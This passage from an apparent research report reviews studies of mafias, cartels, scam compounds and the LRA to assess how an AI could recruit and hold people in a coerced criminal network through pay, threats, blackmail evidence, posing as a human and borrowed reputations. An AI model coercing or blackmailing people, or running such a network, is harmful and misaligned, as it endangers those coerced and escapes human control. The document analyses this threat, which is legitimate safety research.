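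| Players who cooperated when a third person could punish | 65.2% | 66.7% | 34.8% |
| Third persons who punished a player for cheating a cooperative partner | 95.7% | 67.4% | 56.5% |
| Third persons who punished a player although both had cooperated | 45.7% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Third persons who punished a cooperative player whose partner had cheated | 8.7% | 52.2% | 0% |

Camorra members were the most cooperative group when nobody could punish them, and the most willing to punish cheats. But the possibility of punishment made them cooperate less. Nese and colleagues interpret this as a rejection of rules imposed from outside. The questionnaires give that interpretation some support, since the drop was larger among members who felt in control of their own lives. However, students' cooperation fell even further, so the reaction isn't unique to the Camorra. The punisher was also another Camorra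 member rather than an outsider.

The punishments were heavy enough that cheating a cooperative partner paid less, on average, than cooperating with one. Camorra members who cheated a cooperative partner kept an average of about 11 of the 40 tokens after punishment. Those who cooperated with a cooperative partner kept about 21 of the 30, because the third person sometimes punished them too. The players did not know these averages when they chose.

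Only ordinary criminals cooperated more under the threat of punishment, and the increase was not statistically significant. They also often punished players who had trusted a cheat, which Nese and colleagues see as a sign of opportunism. Software that recruited strangers online would probably find more people like these than people as loyal to their own group as Camorra members. Threats might influence them, but they would be less likely to cooperate when nobody was watching.

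The Camorra members may have cooperated partly out of caution. The researchers read out the identification numbers of each pair and posted the winnings in the recreation area, so some members may have doubted that their choices would stay secret. The two groups also lived in different prisons, and the Camorra sample included men convicted of murder and drug dealing, while the ordinary prisoners had committed property crimes.

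### Leniency and distrust

Two people who hold each other's secrets may stay loyal until police arrest one and offer a lighter sentence for incriminating the other. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) studied such offers using price-fixing cartels in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*. Like partners in other crimes, each cartel member knows enough to incriminate the rest.

In the experiment, 256 students in Rome played in pairs as two competing firms. Ordinary competition gave each firm 100 points a round. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but if one charged 7 instead, that player earned 296 and the loyal partner earned 20. Discussing prices made the pair an illegal cartel and exposed both players to a fine. Either could secretly report the cartel after choosing a price but before seeing the partner's. Under the leniency rules, a player who reported alone paid no fine, and if both reported,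 each paid half.

In one version of the experiment, the fine was 1,000 points but the authority could not detect cartels by itself, so players were fined only if one of them reported. With leniency, players still tried to form cartels nearly 50 percentage points less often than with no law, and 25.8 percentage points less often than with the same fine but no leniency. In all 20 cases in which a player undercut the agreed price under leniency, that player also secretly reported the cartel. Without leniency, players who undercut the price also reported the cartel in only 1 of 186 cases.

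Bigoni and colleagues explain the result by how much trust a cartel needs, which can be calculated from the game's payoffs. Each pair had an 85% chance of continuing after every round, so staying loyal to a loyal partner is worth 1,200 points on average. Cheating a loyal partner brings 296 points once and 100 in each later round, or about 863 on average, so loyalty gains 337. If the partner cheats, a loyal player gets 20 points in that round and a player who also cheats gets 171, so loyalty loses 151. Loyalty is therefore the better choice if the partner is at least 31% likely to be loyal, which is 151/(151 + 337).

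With leniency, a cheat also reports. A loyal player then pays the full fine of 1,000, instead of the 500 that each would pay if both reported. A player who stays loyal to a cheat now loses 651 points, so joining the cartel is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner is loyal is at least 66%. A player who puts that chance at 50% would join without leniency but not with it.

Raising the authority's chance of detection from zero to 2% made little further difference when leniency was available. Without leniency, the same increase reduced attempts to form cartels by 16 points. Players who could get leniency apparently worried more about their partners than about the authority.

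Reporting can also hold a group together. When the fine was only 200 points and there was no leniency, players tried to form cartels 59% of the time. When the experimenters removed the option to report, the rate fell to 31.8%. The likely reason is that players could use the fine to punish cheats, much as hawks used the penalty in the venture game. A companion experiment, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), found that leniency deterred cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Rewards for whistleblowers brought prices down to the competitive level.

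In both experiments, partners could incriminate each other. Recruits who knew only the software that gave them orders would have no partner to fear. Leniency would still give each recruit a better alternative to staying, as leniency laws for mafia informers are meant to do, but it could not spread distrust among people who had never met.

### Orders from machines

The players in these games knew that their partners were human. An AI coordinating a coerced network would also need people to take orders from a machine, including orders they think are wrong. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI than from a human, including in an experiment where their choices affected their pay.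 This seems to be partly because people perceive less of a mind in an AI supervisor. The effect also varied with participants' age and their general tendency to comply without objecting.

People do not seem to disregard instructions just because they come from a machine. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins worth ten cents each, which disappeared from the screen one per second. Participants could stop the countdown at any time and keep the remaining coins, but a rule told them to wait for a signal, which came after 12 seconds. Obeying cost them $1.20, and disobeying carried no penalty. The rule was followed by 64.3% of participants who were told that ChatGPT had set it and 63.9% of those told that another person had. But the rule harmed nobody, so it could not have raised the moral objections that an unethical order would.

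In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeated a milder version with either a professor or a robot giving the orders. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of 20 people in each group obeyed to the end. This appears to contradict Lanz and colleagues, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference, and obedience was so high in both groups that there was little room for a difference to appear.

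Other experiments suggest that machines have somewhat less authority than humans. SWPS University, where Grzyb, Maj and Doliński work, reports another experiment in which 63% of participants obeyed a robot and 75% obeyed a human. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a human or robot coach asked participants to continue practising a task when they wanted to stop. They complied more with the human, although most also complied with the robot. Military cadets, who are used to a chain of command, were no more obedient to the robot than civilians were.

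An AI may have particular difficulty punishing people. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites Jois and Wagner's finding that people were less likely to comply with punishments administered by a robot and might not accept its authority to punish. A person who accepts a rule from a chatbot might still object when the chatbot imposes a fine.

It is unclear whether people would be more likely to obey software that seemed more human. Lanz and colleagues' explanation suggests that they would, but Sidney Scott-Sharoni's research at Georgia Tech found that people obeyed robotic-sounding AI more, even though they liked humanlike AI better. People are probably also less likely to obey orders given from a distance. In another Milgram-type experiment, with 40 people in each of four conditions, Doliński found that people were more obedient when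 the experimenter was physically present. An AI that gave orders by text message would lack that advantage, as would a human boss who gave them by phone.

People who want to cheat may not need an authority to tell them to. The Decoder describes research in which people willing to lie for profit followed dishonest advice from an AI just as they did from a human. But in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people told by a human principal to cheat fully were much more likely to refuse than AI systems given the same instructions, even though the people earned money by complying. Criminals who can get software to do a dishonest task therefore have less reason to recruit a person for it.

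These experiments measured obedience without threats. A coerced person only has to believe that the software can harm them, not that it has a right to give orders. Someone who would ignore an AI supervisor's unethical instruction might still obey if the AI held evidence of an affair. Lanz and colleagues' result suggests that software would have more trouble than a human boss getting willing obedience, but it doesn't show whether people would take its threats less seriously. Software could also avoid any such disadvantage by posing as a person.

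### Small stakes and no fear

Each penalty in Bologna cost a hawk only €4, and students in Rome took home about €24 on average. Real compromising information can send someone to prison or end a marriage. Larger stakes would make each secret a stronger threat once someone else had it, but would also give people more reason not to share it. The experiments therefore can't show how common mutual blackmail would be among people with more to lose.

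The prison results also cast doubt on using students to predict how criminals respond to punishment. When a third person could punish, students cooperated about half as often as before, while ordinary criminals cooperated somewhat more.

Participants were also free to refuse. A player in the venture game who stayed out received €4.50, and two people in each group of the robot experiment stopped before the last shock. In a coerced network, refusing brings punishment. Hawks who avoided a dove's one-sided hold over them might have acted differently if the dove could have hurt them for staying out.

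The absence of fear matters most for the leniency results. A student in Rome who reported a cartel under the leniency rules paid at most half the fine and never had to face an angry partner, whereas a gang member who talks to the police may put relatives in danger. If students who reported had also faced a one-in-four chance of losing 4,000 points to revenge, the expected loss from revenge would have been 1,000 points, equal to the full fine. Leniency might then have had little effect unless the authorities could also protect the student.

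## Wiretaps and trial records: how mafias hold their members

Mafia members are much harder to study than students. Researchers cannot sit in on meetings of mafia bosses and can rarely survey members (Reuter and Tonry 2020, *Organized Crime*), so much of what scholars know comes from police and courts. In 1992, bombs killed two leading anti-mafia judges in Italy, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. During the long campaign of prosecutions that followed, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of pages of wiretap transcripts and to the testimony of hundreds of mafiosi who had changed sides.

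These records are biased. The police tap groups they already suspect, so scholars know least about the groups that kept their secrets best. Anyone who suspects a tap says less on the phone, and Berlusconi (2013) noted that researchers had paid little attention to how accurate or reliable wiretap data are. A member who testifies usually hopes for a lighter sentence and has good reason to describe himself as frightened rather than greedy. Retired bosses have a different motive, and Joseph Bonanno, who ran a New York family for over thirty years, called the code of silence a noble principle in his memoirs.

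### Choosing and binding recruits

In the American Cosa Nostra, a recruit started as an associate, a non-member who worked with a member. Thompson describes the next steps using FBI reports from 1959 to 1977, which rely on informants in or close to the organization. A member proposed the associate, who might then wait a long time because new members joined only every few years. Nobody known to have informed on other criminals could join. Until the 1950s, a candidate also had to have taken part in a murder, but after that candidates only had to be prepared to commit one.

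By committing a murder, the candidate showed that he would go through with an order and gave the others evidence against him. At the initiation ceremony, he also swore a blood oath of silence. A gun was present to signify that he would live by the gun and was willing to die by it. Cosa Nostra usually killed members who broke the oath.

The Colombian cocaine syndicates of the 1980s hired people more like a company would. According to research that Reuter and Paoli cite, some had applicants fill in a form about their previous jobs, and some asked for the contact details of close relatives as a safeguard against cooperation with the police. They avoided hiring people with addictions. They enforced silence with pay and threats, and had no rituals to make members value it. When the police broke up one group, its workers readily moved to another.

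Mexican syndicates vary more. The Zetas took their first members from Mexican and Guatemalan army units and relied on military discipline, while blood and marriage connect many members of the Sinaloa cartel. The Colombian method requires the least personal contact of all these, so software could imitate it most easily. It also seems to have produced the weakest attachment to any particular group.

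### Supervision and records

A Cosa Nostra captain was responsible for the conduct of a crew of about 8 to 20 soldiers, the lowest rank of member. Soldiers had to tell their captain about the associates they worked with. Two members who had never met could not reveal their membership to each other, so a third who knew that both belonged had to introduce them. Nobody could write anything down. These rules limited what an informer could reveal, but they also made the boss depend on what the captains told him.

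Prisoners in São Paulo founded the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) in 1993. Its leaders run it from prison, where most of its members also are. Reuter and Paoli describe membership rolls, spreadsheets of weekly drug sales by area code and written records of internal trials. The PCC probably comes closer than any other large criminal group to being administered from a distance, and it shows that a boss need not be free to move around. But thousands of its members live together in the same prisons and can watch one another.

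Scholars know about the spreadsheets because the authorities seized hundreds of PCC documents. *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?* (Henrik Sigstad, 2025) describes a similar problem at Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that paid $788 million in bribes across 12 countries and tracked them in an encrypted computer system. The records incriminated everyone involved, which gave them all a reason to stay loyal. But prosecutors later used those records as evidence, and 77 executives signed plea bargains. An AI running such a network would also need records to supervise people, so it would face the risk Cosa Nostra avoided, that the authorities would obtain those records.

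### Pay, promotion and prisoners' families

Cosa Nostra soldiers received no salary. They ran their own businesses, legal or illegal, and passed part of the proceeds, often about 10%, to their captain, who in turn paid the boss. In exchange, no other member could compete with them, steal from them or interfere with their registered partners. A soldier who left gave up a protected business as well as his friends, which raised the value of staying (*w* in the loyalty condition).

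Ordinary street gangs offer much less. Levitt and Venkatesh (2000), in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*, studied four years of monthly accounts kept by a gang leader. The accounts listed income from drug sales and extortion, and spending on drugs, weapons, wages and tribute to the central gang. The average wage rose from roughly $6 to $11 an hour, but pay was extremely unequal. Levitt and Venkatesh conclude that members stayed mainly for the prospect of becoming rich later.

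The loyalty condition can include that prospect. Suppose a legal job is worth 60 to a member and current gang pay is worth 40. If the member also sees a 5% chance of a promotion worth another 600, the gang is worth 40 + 30, or 70, and no threat is needed to keep the member from quitting. If the member comes to think the chance is only 1%, the total falls to 46, which is less than the legal job is worth. Levitt and Venkatesh add that economic factors alone probably cannot explain why people join or how the gang behaves.

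A review by the Open Society Foundations reports similarly low pay in Washington, where RAND Corporation researchers found that people who sold drugs earned a median of $721 a month from it. But in Medellín, small neighbourhood gangs called *combos* pay salaries above what their members could get elsewhere, according to Tobon (2022). *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?* (Rodgers, 2017) found that dealers in Managua also earned much more than the local median wage. Rodgers attributes the contrast with the Chicago gang that Levitt and Venkatesh studied partly to a different labour market and partly to a less centralized drug trade.

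A gang that pays more than its members could earn elsewhere needs threats only to prevent theft and informing. Software with money could pay well too. It would have more trouble giving recruits hope of promotion, because a program in charge does not retire, die or go to prison and leave its position vacant. It could create ranks below itself, but recruits would have to trust it to award them.

Prison tests members' loyalty most because the state can offer prisoners the most in return for testimony. The PCC spends drug profits on benefits for members' families, and its seized documents outline a fund to lend members the equivalent of $2,500 on release. Members contribute about $130 a month when free and $13 when in prison. A prisoner whose family depends on this support has something to lose by talking, even if he fears nobody. The support also shows other members that the organization keeps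 its promises. An AI starting such a network could show this only by paying for years.

### Quarrels and punishments

Thompson points out that a violent member suffers only part of the harm he causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that killing a rival is worth 50 to a soldier, and that each of the group's 100 members loses 2 from the investigation that follows. Together they lose 200, but the soldier loses only 2, so he gains by shooting unless he expects to be caught. The boss bears more of the loss because he takes a cut of what everyone earns.

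Cosa Nostra therefore forbade members even to slap one another, and only a boss could authorize a killing. It also banned bombs and the murder of police officers, politicians and journalists. These rules did not always hold. In 1967 Tommy Altamura, a soldier in New York's Gambino family, asked permission to have an associate, Tony Esperti, murdered. His superiors refused because there had been too many recent murders in Miami. Soon afterwards, Altamura was shot dead in front of six witnesses, and a court convicted Esperti. Two members then had to travel to New York to prove they had not warned Esperti of Altamura's intentions.

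Members with a grievance were supposed to take it to their captain, who questioned witnesses and tried to settle the dispute. If that failed, the boss could call a "sit-down". Captains usually spoke for the two sides, and the boss asked questions and ruled, often within a few hours. He considered intent, so a member who had robbed another without knowing the victim belonged to Cosa Nostra might go unpunished. Penalties ranged from a reprimand to death. Disputes between families went to a council called the Commission, which the families had created after a short war in 1931.

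Such courts lowered *r*, the chance that loyal members come to harm anyway. Thompson thinks they worked well, though part of the evidence is Bonanno's own claim that business disputes in his family rarely became violent. The Medellín cartel had nothing similar. Its board met occasionally to coordinate shipments, but Pablo Escobar, its best-known leader, killed many fellow traffickers over deals and territory. Other traffickers eventually formed a team to help the state hunt him down.

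The PCC holds trials too, and most of its punishments are nonviolent. A member who fails to pay a drug debt is suspended for 15 days without drugs to sell, and is expelled after a third offence. The PCC executes only a few offenders. Killings in São Paulo's state prisons fell from 117 in 1999 to 11 in 2007, even though the number of prisoners rose from 52,000 to over 150,000. The PCC's rules probably contributed to the decline, but the figures alone are not proof.

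Aziani and Calderoni (2026) explain that non-lethal coercion attracts less attention than murder and can restore obedience without permanently removing anyone, so groups tend to kill only when more is at stake. Los Rastrojos, a later Colombian syndicate, fined its own regional units for massacres by cutting their share of the cocaine revenue. Suspensions and fines require no enforcer, but they work only on people who want to stay, and a coerced recruit might welcome expulsion.

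### Shared violence and kinship on the phone

Transcripts can also show which ties are associated with cooperation. Campana and Varese used phone calls that the Italian police had secretly intercepted over several months from two groups, a Camorra clan based about 50 kilometres north of Naples and a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. They counted 1,370 contacts among 51 core members of the clan and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group.

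For each group, Campana and Varese made grids with one row and one column per member. One grid recorded how often each pair was in contact, the measure of cooperation. Others recorded whether the two had shared information about violent acts, whether they were related, and whether they did the same kind of work. Campana and Varese then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of tie added to the frequency of contact, holding the others constant.

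Ordinary significance tests treat every pair of members as an independent observation. The clan's 1,275 possible pairs are not independent, because a talkative boss belongs to 50 of them. Campana and Varese instead shuffle the members' positions in the grid thousands of times and repeat the calculation each time. A result counts as statistically significant if it is larger than at least 95% of the results from the shuffled grids.

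Shared information about violence predicted more contact in both groups and had a larger effect than kinship. In the clan, two members were also in contact more often if both were close relatives of the boss, and in the Russian group extended kinship seemed to play some part. In an article for Canada's federal police, the RCMP, Campana adds that the effect of violence extended to tasks that don't require it, such as obtaining clean bank accounts, and even to money laundering in new territories, where violence would do harm.

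Campana and Varese interpret the shared information as a hostage, but people who talk more also have more chances to mention violence. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of including such a mention. A pair that makes 100 calls then has about an 87% chance of discussing violence at least once, compared with about 10% for a pair that makes five. Discussing violence would therefore appear to predict contact even if it created no bond. Neither shuffling the grid nor the result for nonviolent tasks can rule this out. Close associates may also confide in each other because they already trust each other.

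The clan's practice is better evidence that the bond was deliberate. In a passage that the Washington Monthly quotes, Campana and Varese report that the boss made everyone present at a murder fire at least one shot. Each of them then had evidence against all the others, and none could claim to have only watched. This closely resembles Schelling's suggestion that a person commit a crime in front of a partner to guarantee silence.

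A program could store evidence against every member, but it could not commit the crime with them. The clan's rule binds members because they are all equally exposed. If a program used the same rule, the rule would bind members to one another rather than to the program, and people who trust one another that much might find it easier to leave together.

### Family and clan in the 'Ndrangheta

*The dynamics of criminal collaboration* (Calderoni, Lerner and Bright, 2025) compares two kinds of tie, kinship and membership of the same clan. It uses court documents from three police investigations of the 'Ndrangheta between 2006 and 2011: Crimine in Calabria, Infinito in Lombardy and Minotauro in Piedmont. The documents cover 1,559 meetings and about 2,500 phone calls. In the 'Ndrangheta, blood families combine into a *locale*, a clan that controls a town or neighbourhood and has its own boss and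 treasurer.

Their model estimates how likely a given set of people is to hold the next meeting. A tie multiplies that likelihood by *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the tie's coefficient. A kinship coefficient of 2.00, for example, means that two relatives are 7.4 times as likely to hold a two-person meeting as two unrelated but otherwise similar people.

| Effect on meetings: coefficient (factor) | Minotauro | Infinito | Crimine |
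| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinship, ignoring clan | 3.52 (34) | 3.17 (24) | 3.90 (49) |
| Kinship, with clan taken into account | 2.00 (7.4) | 1.49 (4.4) | 2.53 (13) |
| Same clan | 3.35 (29) | 3.12 (23) | 2.94 (19) |

Much of the apparent effect of family is therefore an effect of clan, because relatives tend to belong to the same clan. Family still matters when the model takes clan into account, but less than clan does. In Lombardy and Piedmont, at least half of the people in the files had no recorded relative among the others, so even this mafia, known for its family ties, could not rely on kinship alone.

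The results for phone calls are similar but generally weaker. Being in the same clan multiplied the likelihood of a call by between 2.7 and 14, compared with 19 to 29 for a meeting. Calls are easier to arrange and often concern routine matters, while meetings can be held to perform ceremonies or make decisions. An organization run by software would have calls but no meetings, unless it got its members to meet one another.

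Calderoni and colleagues also found that two people who had each met the same third person were less likely to meet each other, once the model accounted for their other ties. Members seem to have kept some of their contacts apart. This separation protects against informers and makes it harder for unhappy members to find one another.

The study did not measure shared violence, so it cannot confirm Campana and Varese's ranking. Both studies measure how often people deal with each other, which is only indirectly related to whether they would stay silent if arrested.

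### How much of this is fear?

Nearly every group here killed people who betrayed it, so fear is part of the explanation. How much fear explains is hard to measure, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. A low number of executions in the PCC could mean that members are content or that they are terrified. The ties between members also overlap, since a man's cousin may belong to the same clan and know about the same murder.

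Sigstad used a language model to identify what had allowed the parties to trust each other in 6,486 cases of illegal dealing from 173 countries. Ongoing relationships, including kinship, friendship and repeat business, appeared in 84% of drug-trafficking cases. The parties' standing in a wider community appeared in 29% of organized-crime cases, compared with 89% of tax-evasion cases. A relationship can involve fear, however, and Sigstad mentions repeated punishment alongside kinship as a source of trust among traffickers. Sigstad had not yet checked the model's coding against a planned sample of 80 human-coded cases.

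Comparing whole organizations gives a rougher but more useful answer. The Medellín cartel had plenty of money and was as frightening as any mafia, but its members had little shared identity. Escobar hired much of his violence from street gangs, which worked for him as long as he could pay. When he attacked the Colombian state, the state destroyed the cartel. The Sicilian Cosa Nostra attacked the Italian state in the early 1990s and survived, though it was much weaker and many of its members had become state witnesses. Reuter and Paoli make this comparison, but the two governments also fought differently. Colombia used its army and had American help.

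Very few state witnesses have come from the 'Ndrangheta compared with the Sicilian mafia or the Camorra, as Calderoni (2012) notes in *The structure of drug trafficking mafias*. Kinship may partly explain this, since a member of the 'Ndrangheta who testifies may have to accuse a father or a brother. But Calderoni also points out that the 'Ndrangheta received less attention than the Sicilian mafia for years, and fewer investigations would produce fewer witnesses even if its members were no more loyal.

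Fear and pay can therefore hold a large group together for a decade or more, but the groups that lasted a century also had kinship or a shared identity. Software could offer pay and make threats more easily than it could become part of a family. It might not need a reputation of its own. A Colombian security official told researchers that smaller gangs extorted people in the name of Los Rastrojos, sometimes paying to use the name and sometimes not. A borrowed name may be enough to make a shopkeeper hand over money, but it may not be enough to make members carry out orders and keep secrets for years.

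## Case studies of people forced to work for criminal groups

Most mafia members wanted to join, and Cosa Nostra could wait years for a suitable candidate. Other groups have tricked or abducted strangers and put them to work within days. Most of the evidence about these groups comes from survivors, since researchers cannot interview people who died, and those who became supervisors have good reason to keep quiet. Researchers can learn more from survivors' accounts about how people got out than about how many never did. Survivors may also play down how willing they were at first, because official recognition as a trafficking victim can protect them from prosecution.

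### Scam compounds in South-East Asia

Workers in scam compounds defraud strangers online, often by faking a romance and then proposing a cryptocurrency investment. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office, cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. Most had been deceived about the work or the conditions. According to Interpol figures in SBS's *The 'horrific' truth about the romance scammers targeting vulnerable Australians*, traffickers took about 74% of identified scam-centre victims to South-East Asia between 2020 and 2025.

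*Gender, technology and trafficking in persons* (Lawler, Lyneham and Dowling 2026), a report for the Australian Institute of Criminology, draws on consultations with 86 officials, aid workers, journalists and other specialists, and on interviews with three survivors. One survivor, called Nimal in the report, was a Sri Lankan electrician who had lost his job. He answered a Facebook advertisement for data entry in Bangkok and passed a telephone interview. A driver instead took him to a river, where armed men directed him across to a compound. A team leader there made him sign a 12-month contract at 20,000 baht a month. The fee for resigning was 1,000,000 baht, or 50 months' pay.

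Women more often arrived through a friend, relative or boyfriend. Checking a job offer did not always protect people. Zanele, a South African with a degree in education, had checked hers and found that it looked genuine. The people running the compound later demanded $300,000 to let her go.

Operators took workers' passports and phones, and fined those who missed their targets, which increased the workers' debts. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors, including a Bangladeshi man whose contract required him to earn the company $200,000 in 18 months. Most interviewees received some wages, but none received all they had been promised. They worked 16 hours a day or more. At morning assemblies, low-performing teams were often tortured in front of everyone else. One public punishment can raise every onlooker's estimate of *q*, the chance of being punished in the loyalty condition, with less effort than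 punishing each person in private.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of guards and supervisors. Survivors describe armed, uniformed guards, high walls and gates that only the operators could open. Nimal worked in a room with more than 50 people. If each room that size had one team leader, a compound of 10,000 workers would need about 200 team leaders, besides guards, interpreters and the staff who managed contracts and debts. The number could be much higher, since Zanele's supervisors also monitored her conversations. The syndicates needed fewer staff because they used captives against one another. They ordered some workers to beat others, and some of the "controllers" who enforce quotas may be former victims who gained their release that way.

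The arrangement seems to be very profitable. One estimate that OHCHR cites values the industry in the Mekong region at more than $43.8 billion a year, which is about $146,000 per worker if there are 300,000 workers. Both figures are rough, and some of the money comes from the work of people who were not coerced. Lawler and colleagues heard that more recruits now arrive knowing that the job involves committing fraud, though many do not expect to be locked in.

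### How people left the compounds

Some workers left because relatives or embassies paid a ransom, and others because diplomats intervened. Some reportedly had to recruit a replacement. A few got out by refusing to work and enduring the punishment, but operators more often sold such people to another compound. Captors also released people who had become a burden to keep. Nimal got out only after managers had denied him medicine for so long that he thought he might die, and they still took everything he had earned in six months. Managers had Eva, a Ugandan woman, raped for refusing to work, and she became pregnant. A later employer let her go when she went into labour.

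In February 2025, some 7,000 people, about 2% of the estimated workforce, came out of compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. There is no good figure for how many escape in ordinary times. Workers do manage to inform on the compounds. An aid worker told Lawler and colleagues that a group of seven or eight would often share a hidden phone and choose one member to ask for help. But survivors saw police take payments from compound managers, and operators often knew about raids in advance.

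Operators told workers that they would face immigration or criminal penalties if they left, and this was often true. OHCHR found that many survivors went straight into detention, and some later faced charges for crimes they had committed under duress. Thai organizations assisted 34 people whom the authorities had arrested after their release, and a court cleared eight of them in July 2025. When a state prosecutes people who escape, it makes escape less attractive and gives the captors a threat that they don't have to carry out themselves.

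There is little sign that the syndicates tried to inspire loyalty. They rewarded good scammers with alcohol, sex or promotion. Some women formed relationships with bosses for protection, which one aid worker described as "under duress". Zanele used friendliness to gain managers' trust, teaching them to sing and dance. After nine months they cut her debt to a third and let her visit her sick mother. She borrowed the money, left and did not return.

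### Forced recruitment in Mexico

Fake job offers also drew people into Mexican cartels. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel had used the Izaguirre ranch in Teuchitlán for recruitment and training since 2021, Newsday reported. Recruits who resisted risked death, according to the Associated Press article *Jalisco cartel lures recruits with fake jobs through social platforms*. After reports of gunfire in September 2024, the military raided the ranch, freed two captives and found a body. In July 2025, ten men each received a sentence of more than 141 years for one homicide and two kidnappings, African Insider reported.

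What else happened at the ranch is still disputed. In March 2025, a group searching for missing relatives found human remains and more than 150 pairs of shoes there, and several news outlets began calling it an "extermination camp" (Mexico News Daily, *10 CJNG members sentenced to 141 years in prison*, 2025). Federal prosecutors have since denied that mass incineration took place. The searchers accuse them of making no progress (Díaz, *Guerreros Buscadores de Jalisco responde a la FGR por versión sobre incineración*, 2026).

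Mexico's security minister said the authorities had removed 39 online recruitment pages and arrested 49 people over recruitment for organized crime, according to Mexico News Daily's *Alleged CJNG recruiter and 2 police arrested in Izaguirre Ranch ‘extermination camp’*. El Financiero's *Reclutaban jóvenes para el CJNG* (2026) reports that a woman and two municipal police officers received ten-year sentences for recruiting two young men they meant to hand over to a CJNG cell. A recruit who knew of such cases would have good reason not to ask local police for help.

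Public accounts of these cases describe how the cartel obtained people in much more detail than the work they later did. El Occidental's *Alertan por reclutamiento forzado de jóvenes por parte del crimen organizado* (2026) reports that in the neighbouring state of Nayarit, police operations have recovered some forced recruits, while others have been found dead in Jalisco or Zacatecas. Such reports are not enough to determine how many recruits escaped, or whether any came to feel that they belonged.

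### The missing radio technicians

*Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson, 2016) describes a private encrypted radio network that the Zetas used from 2006 to 2011 and that reached from Texas to Guatemala. Dozens of communications specialists disappeared in Mexico from 2008 onward, and many people believe that cartels abducted them to build such systems.

The best evidence suggests that the Zetas' radio network was built by a willing specialist, José Luis del Toro Estrada, who ran a small radio shop in McAllen, Texas. According to his plea agreement, he employed communications specialists to maintain and run the system, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The network already covered most Mexican states by 2008, the year of his arrest, according to Popular Science's *Radio Tecnico*. The best-known abduction came later, in June 2009, when gunmen took nine Nextel technicians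 from a hotel in Nuevo Laredo. At least 27 other engineers and specialists disappeared after that. If the Zetas forced any of these people to work, it was probably to repair or extend the network.

Even that is uncertain. Motherboard's *Radio Silence* cites a count of 36 specialists missing between 2008 and 2012, who may well be the same people, and reports that nobody had asked for a ransom, which suggests that the kidnappers wanted something other than money. But KCUR's *Mexico Busts Drug Cartels Private Phone Networks* (2011) reports that of at least 13 mobile-phone technicians abducted over two years, none had returned alive, so there is no survivor to describe the work.

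Motherboard also quotes people who disagree about whether forced technicians would have been useful. Felipe González, who chaired the Mexican Senate's security commission, was sure that cartels had made them build the infrastructure. Robert Bunker of the US Army War College doubted it, because skilled captives could sabotage the equipment or call for help. He thought it was safer to buy talent, and estimated that a cartel could put a promising recruit through university for less than $250,000. A former Mexican military expert answered that a captive who sent a distress call would be killed, since the criminals were using the network. But he also said cartels were increasingly paying for their relatives to study.

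Paying a specialist did not guarantee loyalty either. Del Toro gave US agents information about the network in return for a lighter sentence, and served less than four years. His information probably helped the Mexican military find the equipment. The Zetas put up new antennas after the soldiers left, so they still had access to skilled people.

### Abducted fighters in Uganda

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group led by the spirit medium Joseph Kony, abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 people during its war against the Ugandan government. The LRA was not a criminal business, but researchers have measured its use of forced recruits unusually well. Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, surveyed 1,360 young people from northern Uganda, about half of whom the LRA had abducted, and interviewed more than 100 former abductees.

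Parties of ten to fifteen fighters raided farms at night and took everyone who could carry loot. Kony often told the fighters to release children under 11 and adults past their mid-twenties once the loot was delivered. A 14-year-old was twice as likely to be abducted as someone aged 9 or 23. Apart from age, place and year, abduction was close to random. Family wealth and education, for instance, made no detectable difference. Differences between younger and older abductees are therefore unlikely to reflect who had wanted to join.

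The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) controlled abductees mainly through violence. More than half were severely beaten, and only 5% ever received a material reward, usually extra food. Even so, about 82% eventually escaped and survived. Less than 1% were still with the LRA, and the rest had presumably died. Of those who left without being released, 61% got away at night or while scavenging, 32% got away in the confusion of battle, and the army rescued 7%.

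People abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) stayed for about nine months on average. At that rate, a force of 1,000 would need more than 1,300 new captives a year to stay the same size. The LRA could sustain such losses because raids took few resources and Sudan supplied it with weapons and bases. In a sample of African rebel groups, Beber and Blattman found that forced recruitment of children was about 40 percentage points more likely among those with foreign government support. The sample contained only about 40 groups, and much of the coding relied on judgement. One explanation is that groups with outside funding have less local goodwill to lose. The same could be true of an AI with its own money.

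Captives were often out of sight, so threats alone could not hold them, and the LRA also manipulated their beliefs. After the government offered amnesty in 2000, Kony banned radios and kept the offer secret even from officers. Commanders told anyone who had heard of it that it was a trick and that the army would kill them. Commanders also made 12% of abductees harm or kill a relative or close friend, and told those who had killed that their communities would never take them back. While the Camorra boss made everyone present fire a shot to bind accomplices to one another, Kony's commanders were convincing captives that they had nowhere to go. In the loyalty condition, this belief lowers the value the captive places on the outside option.

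Kony's religious claims raised captives' own estimate of *q*. Initiates received holy oil, and many believed that Kony could track runaways by its smell.

Beber and Blattman's comparison by age suggests which people these methods affected most.

| Experience reported | Abducted at 11–13 | Abducted at 24–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time held | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| Received promises or political propaganda | 42% | 79% |
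| Felt allegiance to the LRA at some point | 34% | 22% |
| Felt safer in the LRA | 6% | 2% |
| Planned their escape in advance | 49% | 61% |
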